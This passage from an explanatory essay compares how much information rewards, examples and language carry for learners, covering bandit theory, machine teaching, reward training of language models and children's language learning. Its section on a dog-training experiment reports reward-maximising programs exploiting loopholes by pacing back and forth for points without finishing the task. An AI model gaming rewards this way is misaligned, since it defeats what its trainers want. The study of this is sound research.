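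Lu and colleagues also analyse what those bits cost. They measure a learner's regret, which is the reward it misses compared with someone who knew the best actions from the start. At each step they compute an information ratio, the square of the reward the learner expects to miss divided by the bits it gains. If the learner is trying to identify the best action, then

regret ≤ √(bits needed to identify the best action × sum of the information ratios over all steps).

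For example, a player may have a choice of slot machines whose average payouts, between 0 and 1, are unknown. If the player uses Thompson sampling, which picks each machine with the probability that it is the best given the evidence so far, the information ratio is at most about 0.35 times the number of machines. Over 10,000 plays, the formula then limits expected regret to about 340 with 10 machines and about 5,900 with 1,000 machines. Identifying the best of 1,000 machines takes only three times as many bits as identifying the best of 10 (10 instead of 3.3), but the limit on regret is 17 times higher because the limit on the information ratio is a hundred times higher. A lucky or well-informed player may do much better than these upper limits. Lu and colleagues add that if only one machine ever pays, no strategy improves on trying them all, and the child guessing words is in the same position.

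A learner might do better by asking someone than by relying only on its own attempts. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) study learners that can also get information from outside sources without losing reward. They prove limits on regret that depend on how much information the learner has gathered, which lets bits of information be traded against reward. Turing's proposal to replace most rewards with orders relies on a similar trade.

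### What can a teacher do with two examples?

A teacher who chooses the examples can convey far more than one who only marks the learner's attempts, even if each example comes with just a yes or no.

Suppose a pupil has to discover the pass mark of an exam with scores from 0 to 1,000. Each example is a score labelled "pass" or "fail". If the examples are random, the pupil needs about a thousand to find the mark to within a point or so. A pupil who chooses the scores can halve the range each time, starting with 500 and then trying 250 or 750, and needs only ten questions. A teacher who knows the pass mark is 612 needs only two examples, a 611 that fails and a 612 that passes. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives these three figures for finding a threshold on a line to within a thousandth of the line's length. On a scale with n positions, a pupil who chooses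 the scores needs about log₂(n) questions, so a scale a thousand times finer would take ten more, while the teacher would still need only two examples.

Two labels carry only two bits, but identifying the pass mark takes ten. The rest come from the teacher's choice of which scores to show. In a broad sense, that choice is what Turing called an "unemotional" channel, although the teacher is sending examples rather than orders.

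Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this idea into a general measure. A concept, in their sense, is a rule that sorts things into yes and no, such as a particular pass mark. The teaching dimension of a set of concepts is the number of examples that the best possible teacher needs for the hardest concept in the set:

TD(C) = the maximum, over all concepts c in C, of the length of the shortest list of labelled examples that fits c and no other concept in C

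A teacher needs two examples to convey a pass mark. Goldman and Kearns require the examples to work for every pupil who accepts only concepts that fit them. This rules out a code in which the teacher and pupil number all the concepts in advance, and the teacher conveys a concept by showing the example with the same number, whatever its label.

A pupil who asks whether particular things are examples of the concept cannot be sure of identifying it with fewer questions than the teaching dimension, because a teacher could have used any set of questions that identifies the concept, together with the answers, as a list of examples. But the pupil may need many more. If the concept is one word out of 5,000, the teacher needs a single example, the word itself, while an unlucky pupil has to make 4,999 guesses.

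Even the best teacher sometimes needs many examples. If a panel has 1,000 switches and at most one is faulty, the teacher can show that number 412 is faulty by demonstrating that switch, but showing that none is faulty takes all 1,000 demonstrations, because any switch left out might be the faulty one. Goldman and Kearns use an abstract version of this case to prove that the teaching dimension can be as high as the number of concepts minus one. If the pupil already knew that exactly one switch was faulty, one example would always be enough. If the pupil knew a language, the teacher could say in one sentence that no switch is faulty, which conveys about 10 bits because it picks out one of 1,001 possibilities.

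## Why does training language models by reward work when each reward says so little?

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, yet training on such verdicts has greatly improved language models. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) created R1-Zero by taking a model that had only been pretrained and rewarding it for correct final answers and for following a simple layout. They showed it no worked solutions at this stage. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

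### One step of training

Each step starts with a batch of problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers therefore call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It picks its tokens at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. The checker gives each attempt a 1 if the final answer is right and a 0 if it is wrong, and the training program compares each score with the others for the same problem:

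adjustment = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The program then makes every token of the successful attempts more likely and every token of the failed ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

The comparison gives a success a higher score when the problem is harder for the model. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets +2.65, while if seven succeed, each gets only +0.38. But every token in an attempt gets the same score, so, as *RISE* (2026) points out, this doesn't solve the problem of credit assignment, which is working out how much each token contributed to the result.

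### Ord's estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little information reinforcement learning (RL) provides in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He begins with pretraining. A model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so finding out which one comes next provides at most about 16 bits. Knowing how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and knowing the preceding text reduces it much further. He estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

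| Training | Tokens per verdict | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | no verdict needed | about 3 |
| Reward for long reasoning | over 10,000 | under 0.0001 |
| Reward for agent tasks | perhaps 1,000,000 | under 0.000001 |

The second row is based on DeepSeek's models, which wrote about 12,000 to 23,000 tokens per AIME problem. The third row covers long tasks that a model does alone, such as programming jobs, and is partly a guess. In one set of tests, OpenAI's o3 model could use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both input and output. Ord supposes that about a million output tokens would be typical.

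Each reward provides even less information when the pass rate is low. If a learner passes 1 in 1,000 attempts, the verdict on a 10,000-token attempt provides about a millionth of a bit per token. A learner may also spend most of its training at low pass rates. Suppose every tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, which is roughly how language models tend to improve. A learner that improves from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would spend three quarters of its computation below 1 in 100, where each verdict provides less than a tenth of a bit.

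Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Scores for partial success could provide more than one bit per attempt, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few bits. He adds that some information is more valuable than other information. Success at a task nearly always matters, while much of the text on the internet matters little, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment.

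The figure for pretraining is probably too high as well. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which he assumes has capacity for about 3 bits per token of its training text, but that shows only how much the model could store. Much of a well-trained model's remaining prediction error also comes from things it cannot learn. For example, more training won't help it predict the word after "Bob's favourite colour is" when it has no information about Bob, but the training program still adjusts the parameters towards whichever word comes next in the text.

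### How little the training changes

If rewards supply so few bits, a model should need very little room to store what it learns from them. Researchers can test this by limiting how much of the model the training may change.

The usual tool is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Most of a network's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

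W + γBA

where γ is a constant, B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one. At rank 1, the smallest setting, B is a single column and A a single row. A matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 then gets 8,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million.

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported such a test in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by reward on two collections of mathematics problems. Training only a rank-1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model, as far as they could tell given the noise in the results. On one collection, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per verdict, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits, and the adapter had almost ten times as many parameters.

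Thinking Machines Lab makes the same calculation for R1-Zero, which trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 attempts per problem. That is 5.3 million attempts, so the rewards provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs take up.

In a control from the same report, adapters learned to imitate written answers instead, and the low-rank ones fell behind once the collection of answers was large enough. So small adapters can run out of capacity, but they did not when the model learned from rewards.

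*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further. Its method, TinyLoRA, fixes a set of random changes to the model in advance and trains only a few numbers that set how much of each change to apply. Many layers can share the same numbers. After training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) by reward, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 91% of the problems on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems. With 120 numbers it solved 95%. When the model was trained to imitate supplied solutions instead, it solved 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120.

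The size of the improvement on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper gives two starting scores for this model. One is 76%, and the other is 88.2%, taken from another group's earlier work. The gain from changing 13 numbers could therefore be 15 points or only about 3. Results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6 billion parameters could change.

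Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already knew the mathematics and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Two findings fit this. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best performance, and Llama models, which may have seen fewer similar problems in pretraining, needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models. They tested only mathematics, so training 26 bytes may improve a model much less in other subjects.

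### A guarantee from a short description

A small update also makes it possible to prove that a model has learned more than the answers to its training problems. A large update has room to memorise them, so good results on those problems guarantee nothing about others. A small one does not. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a formula. Leaving out some small terms, it says that with 95% confidence

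accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(0.35 × bits in the update / number of training problems)

The subtraction is about 8 percentage points for an update of 7,726 bits and 456,285 mathematics problems. For an update of a megabyte, it would be about 250 points, which would make the guarantee worthless. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, puts the limit on the update's size at a few kilobytes, over 500 times less than a rank-1 adapter needs.

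To make the updates that small, Zhu, Alur and Kang first trained a teacher model by reward for 200 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. Each attempt was marked right or wrong, so the rewards supplied at most 102,400 bits. They then used distillation, in which a student model learns to match the teacher's token-by-token predictions. The student had 4 billion parameters, but they trained only 3,984 numbers and rounded each to one of five values. The finished updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte, and kept 84–97% of the teachers' performance in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above that of the untrained model. Some of that gain may come from learning the required format, since the checkers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the prescribed markers.

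The student learned these few thousand bits from the teacher's predictions as well as from rewards. When Zhu, Alur and Kang trained the tiny adapter by reward alone, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average. So a model may be able to store an improvement in under a kilobyte and still learn it much faster from more detailed feedback.

### Why a few bits can be enough

Training by reward works mainly because pretraining has already raised the pass rate. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would pass one time in a thousand and get 0.011 bits from each verdict. At R1-Zero's starting accuracy of 15.6%, a verdict can provide up to 0.62 bits, more than fifty times as much. The model also has many successes to reinforce from the first step, so single lucky attempts matter less.

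Experiments on simulated robots suggest that reward training works better when a model has some early successes. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), models that succeeded at a task at least once in their first tests reached an average success rate of 91.7% after reward training, while those with no successes reached 26.0%. The tasks without successes may have been harder. But when the models first learned from artificial demonstrations of the tasks, their success rates after reward training were 28.7 and 55.9 points higher on two groups of tasks than without the demonstrations.

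The bits from rewards are also about exactly what the trainer wants. To imitate a written solution, a model has to learn its phrasing and notation as well as its method, and the text doesn't mark which parts matter. Morris and colleagues argue that rewards separate the parts that matter from the rest, because features of an attempt that affect success correlate with high scores, while the effects of other features average out over many attempts.

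Suppose that pretraining has given a model 1,000 ways of approaching a mathematics problem, and that the model picks among them at random. Identifying the best one takes only 10 bits of information, and the model can then use it on every later problem. Teaching the model the 1,000 approaches through rewards would take far more bits, as would teaching it the words of "Casabianca".

Some people make the stronger claim that rewards work better than having a model imitate its own successful attempts. In both methods, the only new information is which attempts succeeded. Imitation provides an error to learn from at every token, but the model wrote those tokens itself, so they add no further information. The claim therefore need not count against an explanation in terms of bits.

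Training by reward is also nearly the same calculation as imitating successful attempts. A basic policy gradient multiplies the update from each attempt by its reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failures contribute nothing, and the update is the same as for imitating the successes. Subtracting the group's average reward makes the failures count again, but over many attempts it leaves the direction of the update the same and mainly reduces the noise. Any advantage of reward training must therefore come from things such as lower noise, the weight it gives to hard problems, and fresh attempts at every step. Fresh attempts help because old successes gradually stop resembling what the model would write now.

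The experiments described so far do not settle whether such an advantage exists. Morris and colleagues trained their models to imitate supplied solutions rather than the models' own. The results of Zhu, Alur and Kang count against the idea that feedback on every token obscures the useful signal, since their student models learned better from a teacher's token-by-token predictions than from rewards. Developers also combine the methods. Guo and colleagues built R1, the successor to R1-Zero, by alternating reward training with imitation of selected attempts and other material.

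Reward training is often said to need few steps, sometimes only ten for a visible gain, but each step can contain hundreds of attempts. Ten steps of R1-Zero's training contained 5,120 attempts, and the teachers in Zhu, Alur and Kang's study made 102,400 attempts in 200 steps. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 5,000 tokens, they came to about 27 billion tokens. That is hundreds of times less than the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, so reward training looks efficient if one counts only the data for this stage. But that count leaves out the pretraining data, just as counting only 50 labels leaves out the million photographs the learner had already seen.

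### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

If all the attempts at a problem fail, or all succeed, every adjustment is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, from which a model has most to learn, are therefore the ones most likely to teach it nothing. For groups of eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the pass rate:

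| Pass rate | Groups of eight with a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 8 | 66% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 9 in 10 | 57% |

Developers can avoid much of the waste by choosing problems that suit the model and moving to harder ones as it improves. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), all three models tested did best on average when trained on problems of medium difficulty, given the same number of attempts. Developers can also break up a problem that is too hard. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a teacher model turns it into two or three easier problems that together teach the skills it requires. These come with worked solutions, so the teacher model has to be more capable than the model being trained.

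Self-play keeps the difficulty right automatically, because a program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time and its opponent improves as it does. Each result therefore carries nearly one bit of information. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, trained partly by self-play, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished expert players. Mathematics problems, by contrast, don't get harder as the model improves, so somebody has to keep finding harder ones.

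### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

If reward training depends on successes that the model can already produce, perhaps it only makes them more frequent. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. If training raises its pass@1 to 50%, its pass@256 rises only to nearly 100%. By this measure the model has become more reliable at something it could already do.

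In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that reward training often raised pass@1, while pass@k for large k stayed about the same or fell. Training can lower pass@k by making a model's attempts more alike, so an unusual approach that occasionally worked no longer appears.

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three mathematics tests. Ordinary reward training lowered the average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which supports Yue and colleagues. They then tried three rounds of a different method. In each round, they identified which problems the current model could solve within 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that limit, and continued reward training. This raised the average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

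The paper presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its original limits. But a few dozen worked solutions and a better choice of problems made the difference, so the experiment is better evidence for combining rewards with other teaching than for using rewards alone. Two of the three tests also have only 30 problems each, so a single problem changes a model's pass@256 on either test by over 3 percentage points.

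*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) explains how rewards alone could create a new ability. A model may be able to do every step of a long problem but almost never get them all right in one attempt. If a problem has five steps and the model does each one correctly 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts, so it would probably never succeed in 256 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it solves the long problem 59% of the time, even though none of the steps are new to it.

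Some evidence of this also comes from inside a model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tracked features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text, and scored their connection with reasoning. For 13 of them, the score was close to zero early in reward training and clearly positive at the end. The paper concludes that training built these reasoning behaviours from scratch, but the scores could also have risen because training put existing features to a new use.

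Rewards can sometimes teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which this happened when the reward gave credit for parts of a solution. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026), more reward training has also enabled models to do some long tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of extra computation.

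The two sides partly disagree about what "new" means. If a new ability is one that lets a model solve problems it practically never solved before, reward training can add it by combining and strengthening old abilities. If "new" means knowledge the model lacked entirely, such as the vocabulary of an unfamiliar language, a few million rewards are a very poor way to supply it.

### Will the gains be narrower?

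Ord expects the small amount of information in each reward to limit the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that the developers did not have in mind, so a better score in one subject used to come with improvement in many others. Training by reward, by contrast, improves performance on the tasks that are rewarded. Ord recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at single games, but that training on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another.

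The development of R1 partly supports his view. A stage of reward training aimed at reasoning raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Of its scores on two tests of how well it answers general requests, one rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage, which also included rewards for general helpfulness, raised those two scores from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3, but raised the AIME score by less than 2 points.

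Other evidence is mixed. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) used artificial problems that reveal which strategy a model follows. Models could learn the intended strategy on the kind of problem they trained on and still use a brittle one on other kinds. Zhu, Alur and Kang tested each of their students on the other three subjects, and in nine of the twelve combinations its guaranteed accuracy was higher than the untrained model's accuracy. Training on mathematics helped on all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points on general knowledge. But mathematics and general knowledge both required the answer in the same kind of box, so some of that gain may have come from practice with the format.

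### Does the shortage of bits slow progress down?

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* (2025), also argues that reward training improves models slowly as developers add computation. He relies mainly on charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models. Letting o1 use 100 times as much computation for each answer raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in reward training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. Ord estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more pretraining would take a million times more reward training. He says this fits with how little information rewards carry.

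The connection is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model's score rises by b points with every tenfold increase in computation:

score = a + b × log₁₀(computation)

If a method gets 10,000 times less information from the same computation, one has to divide the computation by 10,000, and the formula becomes

score = a − 4b + b × log₁₀(computation)

A constant disadvantage lowers the whole line but leaves it just as steep. Reaching a given score takes more training, but the next tenfold increase in training still improves the score by the same amount. The line becomes flatter only if the disadvantage grows during training.

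The computation per attempt probably does grow, because attempts get longer. R1-Zero's attempts lengthened steadily during training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and each still earned a single reward. If their length increases in proportion to the number of attempts so far, the total computation increases with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in computation then allows only ten times as many attempts, which makes the line half as steep. Ord estimates that the line is only a third as steep as the one for pretraining, so longer attempts could account for a good part of the difference but not all.

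The measurements are also uncertain. Epoch AI objects that Ord read his slopes from a few points on charts, some of which had no numbers on the computation axis, and that training methods have probably improved since o1 and o3. It cites a comparison in which a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computation as the method used for R1-Zero. Both methods learn from verdicts on whole attempts, so the slope must depend on more than the number of bits in a verdict.

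## Do children learn by reward and punishment?

Turing based his model of teaching on how people bring up children. Learning a first language is a good test of the model, since nearly all children do it and most get no lessons. If approval teaches children grammar, parents must approve of grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones.

The psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon looked for this pattern in 1970 and did not find it. *Feedback to first language learners* (Demetras, Post and Snow, 1986) explains that Brown and Hanlon concluded that mothers approve or disapprove of what a child means, regardless of grammar. A child who points at a horse and says "Him a horse" is likely to hear "yes", while one who says "That is a cow" is likely to hear "no". *Brown & Hanlon revisited* (Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman, 1984) confirmed the result for explicit approval and disapproval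 in 40 mother-child pairs, ten from each of four age groups.

Demetras and colleagues recorded four mothers talking to their two-year-olds at home. They coded each reply twice, once for explicit approval or correction and once for its effect on the conversation:

| Mother's reply | Share of replies | When it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 15% | Slightly more after faulty utterances |
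| Explicit correction | 3% | After correct utterances, or equally after both |
| Carrying on the conversation | 50% | After correct utterances |
| Asking what the child meant | 26% | After faulty utterances |
| Repeating the child's words | 23% | It varied with the mother and the kind of repetition |

When one boy said "orange juice", which is grammatical, his mother replied, "No. That one's not orange." In all the recordings, the only explicit approval of how a child spoke was for saying "please".

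Children could not learn a vocabulary from approval alone, even if it always followed the right words, just as they could not learn the words of "Casabianca" from blows alone. English has about 40 distinct sounds, which can form about four billion strings of six sounds, the length of "lantern", so children have to hear words from other people.

Approval could help more with grammar, where the choice is often between two forms. Choosing between "mice" and "mouses" takes one bit of information. But if the parent approves or disapproves based on whether the picture shows mice, the child learns nothing about which form is right.

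### Corrections without a "no"

Questions about what a child meant are more useful for learning grammar because they depend on how the child spoke, but they don't identify the mistake. Demetras and colleagues asked six judges to identify each mistake, and the judges could do so reliably only for mispronunciations such as "evelator". The researchers also counted mispronounced and unfinished utterances as faulty, so some of the questions may have been responses to unclear speech rather than bad grammar. In *Communicative Feedback as a Mechanism Supporting the Production of Intelligible Speech*, Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2022) found evidence from a large collection of conversations that such questions, along with prompt replies, help children to speak intelligibly.

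Parents' replies are a weak guide to grammar. In an invented example, a mother asks for clarification after 35% of her child's ungrammatical sentences and 20% of the grammatical ones. If both kinds are equally common, her reply carries about 0.02 bits of information about whether a sentence was grammatical. The child would have to say the same sentence about 90 times to judge it with 95% accuracy. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) estimated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to judge it from this kind of feedback. He added that no type of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error, so feedback is unlikely to be necessary for learning a language.

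Rephrasing gives the child much more information. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, studied three children learning English and two learning French, all between two and four years old. Adults often checked what a child meant by saying it again in the usual form. Chouinard and Clark argue that because the words change but the meaning doesn't, the child can infer that this is a correction and see where the error was. According to *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage*, adults rephrase 40 to 60% of children's errors before the age of three and a half.

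In one of that article's examples, a French two-year-old says that a truck has "neus", meaning *pneus*, or tyres. The mother answers "Oui, il a des pneus, pneus", and the child says "pneus". If her "oui" were taken as a reward, it would encourage the child to keep saying "neus", but the words after it supply the correction.

Rephrasing also suits the mistakes children make. In a seminar talk, Fourtassi (2026) reported that at least 40% of the errors in children's ungrammatical utterances are omissions of something the grammar requires. If a child says "He going", the reply "Yes, he's going" supplies what was missing, whereas a child who hears only "no" has to guess it.

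Children can use such feedback, but they may not need it. Researchers can separate its effect from that of hearing language by simulating it. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* describes language models that first learned from speech addressed to children. Some of them were then trained further by reward, with another model standing in for a parent who asks for clarification. These models produced more grammatical sentences than those trained only on the speech. So a learner can use this feedback to improve its grammar, at least if it already knows a good deal of the language.

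Children can also correct themselves without anyone responding to their mistakes. Ramscar et al. (2013) argue that children learn from the difference between what they expect to hear and what they do hear. A child who expects an adult to say "mouses" and hears "mice" learns something, even though the adult wasn't correcting the child. Each sentence a child overhears can provide many such tests.

### Why people's rewards mislead a program that maximises them

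Parents do use rewards for other purposes, such as teaching a child to use the toilet. Psychologists have often assumed that these rewards work as food and pain do, by leading the child to seek whatever turns out well for them. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) question this assumption in *Social is special*. If it were right, a good teacher would arrange rewards so that a pupil got the most by doing what the teacher wanted.

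*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people teach this way by asking volunteers to train a cartoon dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach a house in the top right by going up two tiles and right two, without stepping on the four garden tiles. After each move, the teacher could respond with anything from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, no response and praise in between.

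In the first experiment, each volunteer judged 24 dogs, and each dog made a single move. Most volunteers rewarded steps along the path, which left a loophole. If each step towards the house earns 1 point and each step back loses half a point, a dog that walks straight home earns 4 points and the lesson ends. A dog that steps forward and back gains half a point per round trip and can keep doing so indefinitely, so if it cares only about points it will never go in. Of the 39 volunteers whose answers could be analysed, 36 left at least one such loophole. On average, they would even have given a positive total to a dog that walked up the path and back to the start through the garden.

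A teacher can close the loophole by rewarding only the arrival, or by penalizing each step back at least as much as they reward a step forward, but people rarely did either. In another experiment, the dog got better over several days and then performed perfectly for seven days. The volunteers gave smaller rewards as time went on, but they never stopped rewarding the steps along the way.

The volunteers also trained programs that responded to them. Some of these programs maximised the total reward they expected, as standard reinforcement learners do. Nearly all the teachers could get such a program to stay on the path, but it tended to walk back and forth there without going in. Teachers did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps when this happened. They had less success with programs that were better at maximising reward. A simulated teacher with a better scheme of rewards taught the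 task to all of these programs, so it was not too hard for them. The results were similar when the pupil was a cartoon four-year-old and the rewards were degrees of praise.

### Praise as a message

The volunteers did much better with programs that treated each reaction as evidence about what the teacher wanted. Such a program starts with a list of every behaviour the teacher might have in mind. After each reaction it updates the probability of each one:

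new probability ∝ old probability × probability of this reaction if that behaviour were the goal

Suppose the program models a teacher who praises correct moves nine times out of ten and wrong moves one time out of ten. From the starting tile, the dog can go up or right. If it goes up and gets praise, the odds that up is correct rise from 1:1 to 9:1. Praising the same move again raises them to 81:1. The program isn't designed to collect praise, so nothing in it would make the dog go back for more.

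A pupil that reads rewards as messages can get close to Turing's limit of one bit per reward, but cannot beat it. A complete behaviour specifies a move from each of the eight tiles other than the house. Three of these tiles allow two moves, four allow three and one allows four, which makes 2³ × 3⁴ × 4 = 2,592 possible behaviours, or 11.3 bits. But only four tiles lie on the route, and they allow 36 combinations, or 5.2 bits. By Turing's limit, a pupil who gets only a reliable "right" or "wrong" needs at least six reactions to be sure of the route. Six are enough if the pupil can try out the four tiles one at a time and rule out each move that gets a "wrong".

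A pupil can learn from still fewer reactions if it starts with fewer possibilities. A two-year-old who gets a hug for using the toilet may infer that the parents would like this every time, in every house. The child can't infer this from the hug alone and has to know something about parents already. That knowledge is a prior, and a wrong prior can slow learning down. One of the programs was limited to 398 behaviours, those that would make sense if certain tiles were good or bad in themselves. Teachers of the cartoon dogs had less success with it than with the program that included all 2,592, because it started with the assumption that being on the path was the goal.

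The same reaction can also mean different things depending on what the learner thinks the teacher knows. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which people took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher did not know their ability. When they thought the teacher did know it, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, presumably because praise for an easy task suggests low expectations.

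If punishment works as a message, it need not hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect harmless punishments to be as effective as harmful ones if they communicate the same thing (*Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, 2021). The boy learning "Casabianca" by guesswork would get as much information from a shake of the head as from a blow.

These experiments are better evidence about teachers than about children, because the pupils were programs and Sarin and colleagues measured what people expect from a punishment. But the experiments suggest that when people reward a pupil, they rely on the pupil to work out what they mean.

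### Teaching a concept in words

*The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019) compared learning from examples with learning from another person's description. In each pair of volunteers, a teacher studied 50 pictures of invented creatures and found out which belonged to a particular species. The species was defined by a single feature, such as having no wings, or by a combination of several. The teacher then described the species to a student in an online chat, and both sorted 50 new pictures.

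The students saw no examples, but their accuracy was only 5.3 percentage points lower than their teachers'. Explaining the concept also took 57 seconds less, on average, than learning it from the pictures. That saving is uncertain, because the teachers had to click on all 50 pictures even if they understood the rule after ten. Most of the useful messages were general statements, such as "they have saber teeth", rather than descriptions of single creatures.

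Students also picked up their teachers' mistakes. On average, a student and their teacher disagreed on 11.1 of the 50 new pictures, compared with 13.5 when Chopra and colleagues paired the student with another student's teacher for the same species. A description passes on what the teacher believes, and someone still has to learn the concept from examples first.

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, compared teaching by words with teaching by demonstration. The learner steered a figure around a screen to collect shapes, some worth a point and some worth minus one. The shapes differed in colour, outline and fill (solid or hollow), which made eight kinds. Only the teacher could see their values. Between rounds, some teachers sent written messages and others showed the learner how they would play. After ten rounds, the learners said what each kind was worth.

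Words and demonstrations worked about equally well for teaching the simplest rules, such as "blue is good", but words were clearly better for harder ones. In the study's statistical model, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about 1.2 times as high with words as with demonstrations for the simplest rules, and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. If a teacher collected mostly triangles, for instance, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good.

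Words lost their advantage over demonstrations when the teacher and learner could not refer to the same features. In a second experiment, some teachers saw which objects were valuable but not their colours or shapes. They could only write messages like "top left the top 2 are negative", which were little help in the next round, when the layout changed. Even with the simplest rule, their learners scored lower than those who watched demonstrations. Demonstrations worked as well as before because a teacher could show good play without knowing what made an object valuable.

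"Filled pink shapes" is an efficient message only for someone who already knows what pink is, and these adults had learned such words in childhood.

### Showing, copying and exploring

Some skills are hard to put into words. Sumers and colleagues point out that teachers of music, dance, cooking, sport and surgery rely heavily on demonstration, even though their fields have specialised terms. Riding a bicycle is an extreme case. A parent can say "turn the way you're falling", but the child has to learn how far and how fast to turn, and those amounts change from moment to moment. Most of the feedback comes from the bicycle. Many times a minute, a wobble shows the child the effect of the last movement, while a parent running alongside can only call out now and then.

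Imitation lets children learn from people who are not trying to teach them. In three quarters of the demonstrations in *Show or tell?*, the teacher simply played as well as possible. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, children can copy what someone was trying to do even when the attempt fails. This takes some understanding of other people's intentions, as interpreting praise does. Chopra and colleagues consider imitation particularly useful for learning procedures and rituals, but less useful for general ideas, which children cannot watch someone perform.

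Curiosity lets children choose what to find out, which words and demonstrations do not. A child who drops a spoon, then a feather, then a full cup is running tests, much as the pupil looking for an exam's pass mark can choose the most informative score to ask about. Rewards can interfere with curiosity. A review of motivation research, which Ho and colleagues discuss, found that people lose interest in an activity when they feel that someone is using praise to control them, but become more interested when they take the praise as information about how well they are doing.

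## How is language used to teach AI systems today?

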